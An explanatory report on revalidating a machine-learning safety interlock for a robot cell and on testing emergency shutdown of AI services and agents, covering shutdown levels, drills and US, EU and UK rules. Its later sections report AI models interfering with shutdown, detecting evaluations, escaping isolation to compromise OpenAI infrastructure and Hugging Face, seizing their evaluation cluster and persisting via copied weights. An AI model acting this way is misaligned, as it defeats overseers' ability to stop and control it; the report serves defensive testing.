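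The testers can also replay a few hundred stored pictures and compare the scores with those from the acceptance trials. Some graphics processors give slightly different last digits from one run to the next, so the testers need to measure that variation at acceptance. If everything matches, the earlier bound of 0.078% on the miss rate still holds for the model. The proof test then has to cover the lens, the camera's mounting and aim, the cables and the rest of the hardware, with a small number of staged entries.

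A model can give different answers on a new computer even if its file is identical. Chips differ in how they round numbers and the order in which they add them, and engineers often convert a model to lower-precision numbers to make it run faster. New versions of the software libraries can also change the answers. A picture that used to score 0.601 may now score 0.599, and if the threshold for stopping the arm is 0.6, the arm keeps moving. A matching checksum is therefore not enough to show that the model will behave as it did before.

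The testers can avoid staging all 10,000 entries again if they recorded them the first time. At four seconds per entry and 25 pictures a second, the recordings contain a million pictures, which the model can process in 22 hours at 80 ms each. If the new computer misses the same three entries and no others, the same bound applies to it, because it was tested on the same entries. The testers also have to repeat the timing measurements, since the slowest response depends on the computer as much as on the model. They can't reuse the recordings if the camera has changed, because the recordings came from the old one.

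Compare programs do not help after a model is retrained. An engineer can read the few lines that differ between two versions of a ladder diagram, but retraining may slightly change nearly all of a model's millions of numbers, and a list of those changes does not show which pictures the new version will treat differently. An impact analysis therefore cannot justify a partial retest, and the new version needs the full statistical trial.

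Recordings can supply that trial too, but only if nobody used them to train or choose the new version. If a supplier tries ten unacceptable versions, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The buyer should therefore keep the recordings, run the replay, and add new recordings for each update.

Testers should also compare the two versions entry by entry. Suppose the old version missed three entries and the new one misses two, but one of those two is a person crouching behind the conveyor whom the old version found. The total has improved, but the cleaner's protection may have got worse. One entry proves little, but it gives the testers a reason to stage that posture more often.

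Some services run the model on the supplier's computers. The customer cannot take a checksum, and the supplier may replace the model without notice, so the customer cannot confirm that it is unchanged. A contract can fix the version and require notice of changes, and the customer can replay recordings every day to look for unannounced changes. If a change raised the miss rate to 1%, replaying 300 recorded entries would have a 95% chance of showing at least one miss. If it raised the rate only to 0.1%, the chance would be 26%. Comparing the model's scores with earlier ones is more sensitive than counting misses, but neither check would detect a change made after the replay until the next day. It is sensible to give such a model no safety credit and to use it only in addition to a conventional interlock.

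A model that learns in service has no fixed version to which a test result can apply. KAN (2021) argues that engineers used to attribute random faults only to hardware and systematic faults to software, and that most machine learning does not fit this division, partly because a model may keep learning from the data it collects. The argument is weaker for a frozen model, because the same picture still produces the same answer and the only randomness is in which pictures it receives.

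A camera system may learn from staff who press a "nobody there" button after each false stop. Staff who are tired of false stops will sometimes press it without looking. If a colleague is lying behind the conveyor, the model learns to ignore a person in that position. The designer can let a copy of the model learn while the tested version stays in use, and replace the tested version only when the copy has passed its own trial. Each update would need a 22-hour replay, so in practice the designer would update the model a few times a year rather than nightly.

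A camera system's surroundings can change while its model stays the same. If the owner fits new lamps, moves the conveyor or issues winter jackets, the checksum still matches, but the trials no longer resemble the demands on the interlock. These changes don't affect a door switch, so change procedures in conventional plants concentrate on the equipment. For the camera system, the procedure should list the lighting, layout, clothing and products in the cell, and require anyone who wants to change them to check first whether the trials would still cover the new conditions.

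Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them, so the cell also needs monitoring. The number of false stops is one indicator. At a threshold of 0.6, the expected number was about 2.2 a day, or 15 a week. If false stops occur at random, the probability of a week without any is about one in five million, so such a week is a reason to check for a bypass or a camera that has moved out of position.

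Missed people are harder to monitor because nothing happens when the system misses someone. The door switches can help reveal these misses. When somebody opens a door and walks in, the arm has already stopped, and the camera system should remove its signal shortly afterwards. If the log records a door opening without a loss of the signal, someone can check the video to see whether anybody went in. Ten entries a day on 300 days a year provide 3,000 trials by the people who work there, just above the 2,995 needed to support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%. These entries include few of the rare cases, such as someone lying down with a lamp out, so the testers should still stage those.

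### Planned updates and the law

Regulators face the same question when a maker wants to improve a model they have already approved. Repeating the whole approval discourages improvements, but without any new review, the first approval may not hold for the changed model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets makers get approval for some changes in advance.

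FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued in August, recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them (the "modification protocol"), and an assessment of their impact. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then introduce the modifications in the plan without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the guidance explains when a change still needs a new application.

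The changes must stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had authorised plans for several types of device but not yet any "adaptive" AI device, Healthcare Dive also reports. The plans had so far been a way to move between tested versions.

The FDA has no authority over a robot cell, but the buyer could write a similar plan into the contract. The plan might allow the supplier to retrain the camera system twice a year on new pictures from the cell, without changing the camera. The buyer would accept a version only if it missed no more than three of 10,000 entries that the supplier had never seen. At two minutes each, staging that many new entries takes two weeks of round-the-clock work, so the buyer may settle for one update a year. The buyer would be relying on the test method instead of judging each new version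 separately, so a weak method could let through one bad version after another.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before that date can stay on sale. The regulation always requires an outside assessment for "self-evolving" safety components and for machines with such systems built in.

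Sources disagree on whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving. Technology's Legal Edge's *The interplay between the new Machinery Regulation and artificial intelligence* (2022) reported a proposed amendment that would have limited the rules to systems able to evolve during regular operation. The final list does not contain that limit. Intertek, which sells certification services, interprets the rule in *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* as possibly covering models with fixed parameters. The law firm Gowling WLG goes further in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), applying the rule to any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions.

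The dispute may make little difference for the camera system. The regulation separately lists devices that detect the presence of people, and Gowling WLG says these need an outside assessment unless the maker has fully applied the harmonised standards. If no harmonised standard covers trained models, the maker would need the assessment however the dispute is resolved.

Several of the regulation's requirements deal directly with changes:

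- Neither the machine nor its operators may alter the settings or rules of a safety function, even during a learning phase, if the alteration could create a hazard.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software is installed, and must collect evidence of any modification.
- A log of the safety software versions loaded after delivery must remain available for five years after each upload.
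- The design must allow the user to test the safety functions, and the maker must supply any special equipment needed to do so.

The rule on settings makes it hard to justify a safety model that learns in service without supervision. The cell's buyer can cite the rule on testing as a good reason to demand a replay facility.

The regulation is less helpful on updates that make a model worse. It defines a "substantial modification" as one that the maker did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. Retraining that the maker planned is outside the definition, although the original risk assessment must cover the foreseeable evolution of a self-evolving system. Unplanned retraining that slightly raised the miss rate might also fall outside it if nobody concluded that the cell needed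 another guard. The buyer should therefore make revalidation a condition of every model update, whether or not it counts as a substantial modification.

In July 2026 the European Union removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's article on post-market monitoring, the duty most relevant to a model whose surroundings change.

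Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo". That criticism is only partly fair, because the same amendment also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to August 2028. The article's point about records is stronger. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The machinery regulation requires self-evolving systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that national authorities can check compliance, and a maker who considers a frozen model outside the definition may not record anything. The cell's buyer can put the recording requirement in the contract and keep the pictures from every stop, along with the version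 of the model that processed them.

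## Testing the emergency shutdown of AI services and agents

The robot cell's interlock stops one arm, and a meter on the supply shows whether the power is off. A large AI service runs on thousands of chips, often in several buildings and partly on other companies' computers, so cutting the power in one building may only move the work to another. Path checks and function tests still apply, but the testers first need to list the places where the AI runs and the people who can stop it in each.

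### Levels of shutdown and who controls them

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, describe shutdown at several levels, from chips and buildings to the software and networks through which an AI acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" with the technical control to carry out a shutdown, and these are not always the company that developed the model. At each level, owners can take narrow or broad actions. In this table, the actions on chips and networks come from their account, and the other entries are illustrations.

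| Level | Likely owner | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |
| Network | Network or cloud operator | Block one address | Cut connections among many addresses |
| Access to the model | Company that sells access | Suspend one account | Turn away all users |
| Tools that the AI uses | Company that runs the AI | Cancel one password | Block the program that links the model to its tools |

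The level of shutdown needed depends on the incident. If a criminal misuses a commercial service, blocking an account or an address may be enough. If an AI has left its test environment without its developer's knowledge, several broad actions may be needed at once, and the people responsible for them would have to coordinate.

Suppose a developer sells access to a language model that runs at five sites. People chat with it, and businesses also run it as an agent that works through long tasks by itself and can send email, run programs and pay invoices.

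| Site | Who can stop the model there |
|---|---|
| 1. Developer's main data centre | Developer |
| 2. Developer's backup data centre, which takes over if site 1 fails | Developer |
| 3. Computers rented from cloud company P | Developer, through P's control panel, or P |
| 4. Cloud company Q, which sells the model to its own customers | Q |
| 5. A bank's private installation | The bank's staff |

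At sites 4 and 5, the developer can only request a shutdown. Its contracts should therefore require Q and the bank to act on such a request, keep someone on duty who can do so, and take part in the tests.

### From the decision to the confirmed stop

In the robot cell, a switch detects the open door and a program decides to stop the arm. For an AI service, people usually detect the problem and decide to shut the service down, so the shutdown is more like the cell's emergency-stop button than its door interlock. Testers therefore have to check the human decision as part of the shutdown path. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, argues that it is easier to authorise a shutdown in law than to settle what evidence triggers it, who may act and whether anyone has tried the procedure.

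Testers can check how duty officers make the shutdown decision by writing 20 short case files, ten of which meet the written criteria, and giving the same files to each officer separately. If two officers disagree on six of the files, the criteria are too vague. The ten files that do not meet the criteria matter as much as the ten that do, because an officer who always chose to shut down would still get those ten right.

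At random times, including nights, the testers ring the duty officer and deputies who are authorised to shut down the system, and record how long each takes to answer. Each officer then logs in to the shutdown controls so the testers can find expired passwords and people who have changed jobs.

In a path check, the officer sends each site a command that disturbs nobody, such as "report your version and status", using the same login and route as a real shutdown. If a site reports a different version from the one on the list, the list is out of date.

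A reply of "command accepted" shows only that the shutdown command arrived. The nuclear inspection robot had the same weakness, because its safety program recorded "stopped" as soon as it had sent the stop command. Better evidence comes from a power meter on the racks, traffic counters on the network boundary, the cloud company's usage records, and a test account that sends a request every second from outside, because the AI neither runs these nor reports their results. Testers need more than one of them, because the test account shows only that one way of reaching the service is closed, and the power reading may barely change if other programs share the chips.

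### Twenty function tests

H.R. 9917, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, lists four actions that a developer must be able to carry out, each of which becomes a function test.

| Action | What the testers do first | Expected result | Evidence from outside the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop inference (running the model to produce output) | Send steady requests and start one long job | New requests fail and the long job stops partway | Chip activity falls to its idle level |
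| End user access | Keep one session open and prepare a new login | Both fail, including the session already open | Traffic counter shows no user reaching the model |
| Suspend an account | Run agents on two test accounts, then suspend one | One agent stops and the other carries on | Traffic counter for each account |
| Shut down | Run the service normally, then restart the computers after the stop | The model stays off, and its files and logs survive | Power meter, chip memory and a check of the stored files |

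Four actions at five sites make 20 tests. Running them before an incident may show that some actions are impossible at some sites. For instance, the developer cannot suspend an account at site 4 because Q holds the accounts.

The four actions stop different things. Ending user access leaves the model running for the developer's own staff and agents, so it would not stop an incident inside the company. Suspending an account should affect only that customer, so the test needs a second customer's account to check that it keeps working. The bill also allows suspension by "use pattern", which depends on a detector that recognises the pattern. Testers have to measure the detector's misses and false alarms, as they would for a filter for harmful requests.

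A full shutdown under a government order also requires the developer to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its telemetry (the records of what it did). Switching off the power could destroy logs that exist only in memory, so testers should check afterwards that the records run up to the moment of shutdown.

Each test should begin with the service running normally. If testers cut off user access and then test the command that stops inference without first restoring access, no requests will be arriving, so the second test may pass even if the command is broken.

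Shutdown tests need a separate check for automatic restarts, because cloud software commonly restarts programs that stop unexpectedly. This is useful in normal operation but undoes an emergency stop. A robot arm that moves again when its guard door shuts has the same fault.

Even if all 20 tests pass, the service as a whole may not stop. When the testers stop site 1, its work moves to site 2, and when they later stop site 2, the work moves back. The testers therefore need four more tests, one for each action, each performed on all five sites at once.

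The robot cell's two power switches are in series, so either can stop the arm. The five sites work the other way round, because the hazard continues if even one keeps running. Suppose each site fails to stop on 1% of demands, independently of the others. The probability that at least one keeps running is

$$1-(1-0.01)^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

To bring that down to 1%, each site could fail on at most about 0.2% of demands. Every new hosting partner makes the shutdown a little less reliable.

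### What a passed table misses

**Unlisted copies.** The table covers only the listed sites, but a research team may have kept an older version on a spare machine, or somebody may have stolen the weights. In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices single out two dangerous ways for an AI to persist, which are copying its weights and running where nobody is monitoring it.

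To find a missing column, testers have to compare the list with records kept for other reasons, such as invoices for rented chips and logs of who read the weights file or of unexplained traffic leaving the network. More function tests will not reveal it. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot shut down the downloaded copies, and the table should include this.

**Agents on other systems.** *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper, reports that during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and its computers would not have been on any list of places where OpenAI ran its models.

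Stopping a model does not stop programs that its agent has already started elsewhere. To check for this, testers have an agent start a harmless program on a separate machine, where the program writes the time to a file every minute. They then shut the model down and look at the file an hour later. If the file is still growing, the shutdown procedure needs another step that cancels the agent's logins and finds the programs it started. If a program is running on someone else's machine, only the machine's owner can find it, so the procedure also needs a way to reach that owner.

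An agent may order a payment a second before it is shut down, and the money can still leave the account after every meter shows that the model is off. The written requirement should define what happens to such instructions, for example that payments wait in a queue and that a shutdown freezes the queue. In the test, the agent orders a one-dollar payment to an account that the developer owns, and the officer gives the shutdown command while the payment is waiting. The payment should stay in the queue until a person releases or cancels it. Email usually goes out at once, so the test can only check for a complete list of what the agent sent.

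### When the AI does not cooperate

In experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. According to Pasadena Now, a 2025 report on California's AI policy cited an assessment that found the most advanced models can detect when evaluators are testing them. A model that stops on request in every drill might therefore still behave differently in an emergency.

An emergency shutdown should work however the model behaves. The procedure may begin by telling an agent to finish its work and exit, which avoids leaving files half written, but it needs a time limit after which someone cuts off the agent's chips, network access or logins from outside. Testers should run the procedure at least once without first telling the agent to exit.

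Testers can also replace the model with a stand-in, as they use a dummy instead of a person in the robot cell. The stand-in is an ordinary program that keeps the chips busy and sends network traffic. It cannot recognise a test and has no code for responding to a stop request. If the shutdown stops the stand-in, the shutdown does not need the model's help.

Separation matters here for the same reason as in the cell. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a set of lectures by a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, treats the Hugging Face incident as close to what an attempted takeover would look like. According to the published introduction, the agents took over the cluster of computers that was running their evaluation. If the only stop command had run on that cluster, the agents would have controlled the equipment it ran on.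 The shutdown controls, the contact list and the measuring instruments therefore belong on separate computers with separate logins. A tester should try to read or change each of them using an agent's login, and every attempt should fail. NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend designing controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

Separating the shutdown mechanism from the agent does not help detect dangerous behaviour. Staff and monitoring programs still have to interpret what the agent is doing, and the agent can influence what they see. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents that hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". A shutdown that works in two minutes would have made little difference until somebody noticed the hacking.

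### Live drills

Tests on a spare copy of the service leave out the real traffic, the real staff and the other companies. Only a drill on the live service includes them, and it interrupts people who depend on it. A sensible programme works up to that:

1. Officers work through written cases around a table.
2. Testers do the path checks at all five sites.
3. Testers run the four actions on a copy with artificial traffic.
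4. They stop one live site at a quiet hour, after warning its users.
5. They stop all five sites together.

A drill should measure the time to a confirmed stop, from the first alert to the independent readings. These figures, in minutes, are invented.

| Stage | Weekday afternoon | 3 a.m. on a holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the alert | 5 | 20 |
| Staff work out which accounts and sites are involved | 10 | 25 |
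| An authorised person answers and decides | 5 | 30 |
| The command reaches all five sites | 10 | 40 |
| The last site stops | 2 | 2 |
| Independent readings confirm it | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 120 |

An agent that acts every two seconds takes 960 actions before the last site stops if the shutdown is in the afternoon, and 3,510 if it is at night. The computers account for only two minutes of the delay in either case. Most of the rest is the time people take, including the bank's staff, whom somebody has to telephone. An announced weekday drill measures only the afternoon delay, so some drills should be unannounced to the staff who have to respond.

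The night-time figure also determines how long payments should wait in the queue. If the last site stops 117 minutes after the alert, a one-hour wait lets some payments through, while a two-hour wait holds them all with three minutes to spare. The wait serves the same purpose as the safe distance around the robot arm, but it means slower payments for customers. The developer could shorten the wait by freezing the queue as soon as the alert arrives, before anyone has decided on a shutdown.

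Stopping one site at a time is like testing a valve by partly closing it. It finds most faults at that site, but it cannot show what happens when no other site can take the work, or when one officer has to stop sites 1 to 3 and reach Q and the bank at the same time. It may also miss a circular dependence. For example, if staff use the AI service to look up the bank's telephone number, they will discover the problem only when the whole service is off.

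Suppose that changes to the service introduce an average of one hidden fault a year that would defeat the shutdown. With one full drill a year, the shutdown would be broken about 37% of the time. If monthly partial drills find 80% of these faults and the yearly full drill finds the rest, the figure falls to about 12%. (The simple formula λT/2, where λ is the fault rate and T is the time between drills, does not work here because λT is too large.) These faults come from mistakes, which do not occur at a steady rate, so the numbers are useful only for comparing schedules. Even so, yearly drills seem too rare for a service that changes every week.

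Drills cannot support a strong statistical claim. Showing with 95% confidence that the shutdown fails on fewer than one demand in ten takes 29 drills without a failure. At one full drill a month, that is almost two and a half years, during which the service would change many times. Most of the confidence must come from keeping the shutdown controls simple and separate, and from repeating the path checks after every change.

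### What the laws and proposals ask developers to test

The law requires very little of this. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing safety incidents and to report critical ones, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required a kill switch and outside audits. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes Senate Bill 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

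Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law. As introduced, it would require developers to be able to carry out the four actions but not to test that ability routinely. After an emergency order, the developer would have to confirm that it had complied, and the government would verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Such an audit is a good check on the company's honesty, but it comes too late to test the switch, because the first real trial would take place during the emergency.

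Under the bill, a developer that corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it has not broken the law, so it can run drills without being penalised for faults it fixes in that time. The government would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days, and these could include drills. The bill covers less than its title suggests. It applies only to companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and its definition of an incident leaves out "red-teaming or other structured testing". A developer could argue that an escape during an internal evaluation, such as the one that reached Hugging Face, falls outside that definition.

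California has gone further towards testing, though so far only in proposals. Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 asked state agencies for advice on requiring a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis". Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises it as calling for verified containment protocols and a state power to order an immediate shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a recommendation that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency.

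| | Test before an emergency | Check after an order |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 53 (law) | Published safety framework, no specific shutdown test | No state power to order a shutdown |
| H.R. 9917 (introduced) | None required | Developer confirms, then the government audits |
| California report (recommendations) | Developer demonstrates a shutdown; licensed organisations assess developers continually | State emergency office investigates and updates its guidance |
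| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Drills and outside auditors | Not applicable |

If a rule requires only a "demonstration" of shutdown, a developer could comply by stopping one copy of the AI at its main data centre on a weekday afternoon. A useful rule would require the test to cover all sites, start unannounced, be confirmed by evidence from outside the AI and finish within a maximum time.

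The verifier's independence also matters. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous, of the auditing nonprofit METR, as saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories they assess. The California report suggests the state might assign auditors itself. The September order gives state officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements for independent verification organisations, so even a law passed this winter would have to wait for licensed verifiers.

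That law may come soon. On 23 November Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on 7 December. At the federal level, Wiblin sees signs of large majorities for kill switches in both parties (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*), but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

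The proposals include no British bill, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has issued advice. On 20 August 2026 it published interim recommendations for organisations that build or run agents, which formal guidance will later replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. They include an emergency shutdown capability, so that an organisation can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, as reported in CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The NCSC also advises organisations to log what agents do and make each action traceable to a particular system or user. Without these records, an organisation could not limit its response to suspending one account.

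### Unworkable, disruptive or a target

The four shutdown actions are ordinary engineering while a model still runs only where its developer put it, and an incident has to pass through these earlier stages before the model has copied itself elsewhere. Some critics doubt that a shutdown can work at all. Christiano argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds, and Jason Goldman, one of the advisers on the California report, counts whether a model "can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). They are probably right about a capable AI that has already copied itself to unknown computers, and no drill at five known sites would show otherwise. Christiano concludes that developers should probably slow down until they have the security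 and governance to brake later, which is a reason to build and test the means of doing so.

Of the objections to emergency shutdown, disruption has the most evidence from other industries, where staff bypass interlocks that stop the plant too often. H.R. 9917 would have the government consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and it lists gentler measures, such as slowing the service, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Under California's proposal, the state could use only the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and would lift the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Gentler measures reduce the harm of a mistaken shutdown, but each one adds another row of five tests to the table. An earlier version may also share the fault that caused the incident,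 so testers should check the backup or earlier version as well as the service it replaces.

A switch that can turn off a service used by hospitals and banks is a target for attackers, and a government could misuse it. Requiring two officers to agree gives some protection, but it makes the shutdown less likely to work when someone needs it. If each officer is independently out of reach 10% of the time, requiring two particular officers fails on 19% of demands. Letting any two of three officers act fails on only 2.8%, and a single stolen login still cannot stop the service. Testers should check that two officers can shut the service down while the third is unreachable, and that one officer cannot do it alone.

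Government misuse of shutdown orders is mainly a matter for the courts. Under H.R. 9917, a developer could petition against an order within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but the petition would not suspend the order. Orders under California's version would also take effect before judicial review, though a developer could seek a temporary injunction. A wrongly ordered shutdown could therefore last for days, so hospitals and banks that depend on the service need a tested way of working without it.
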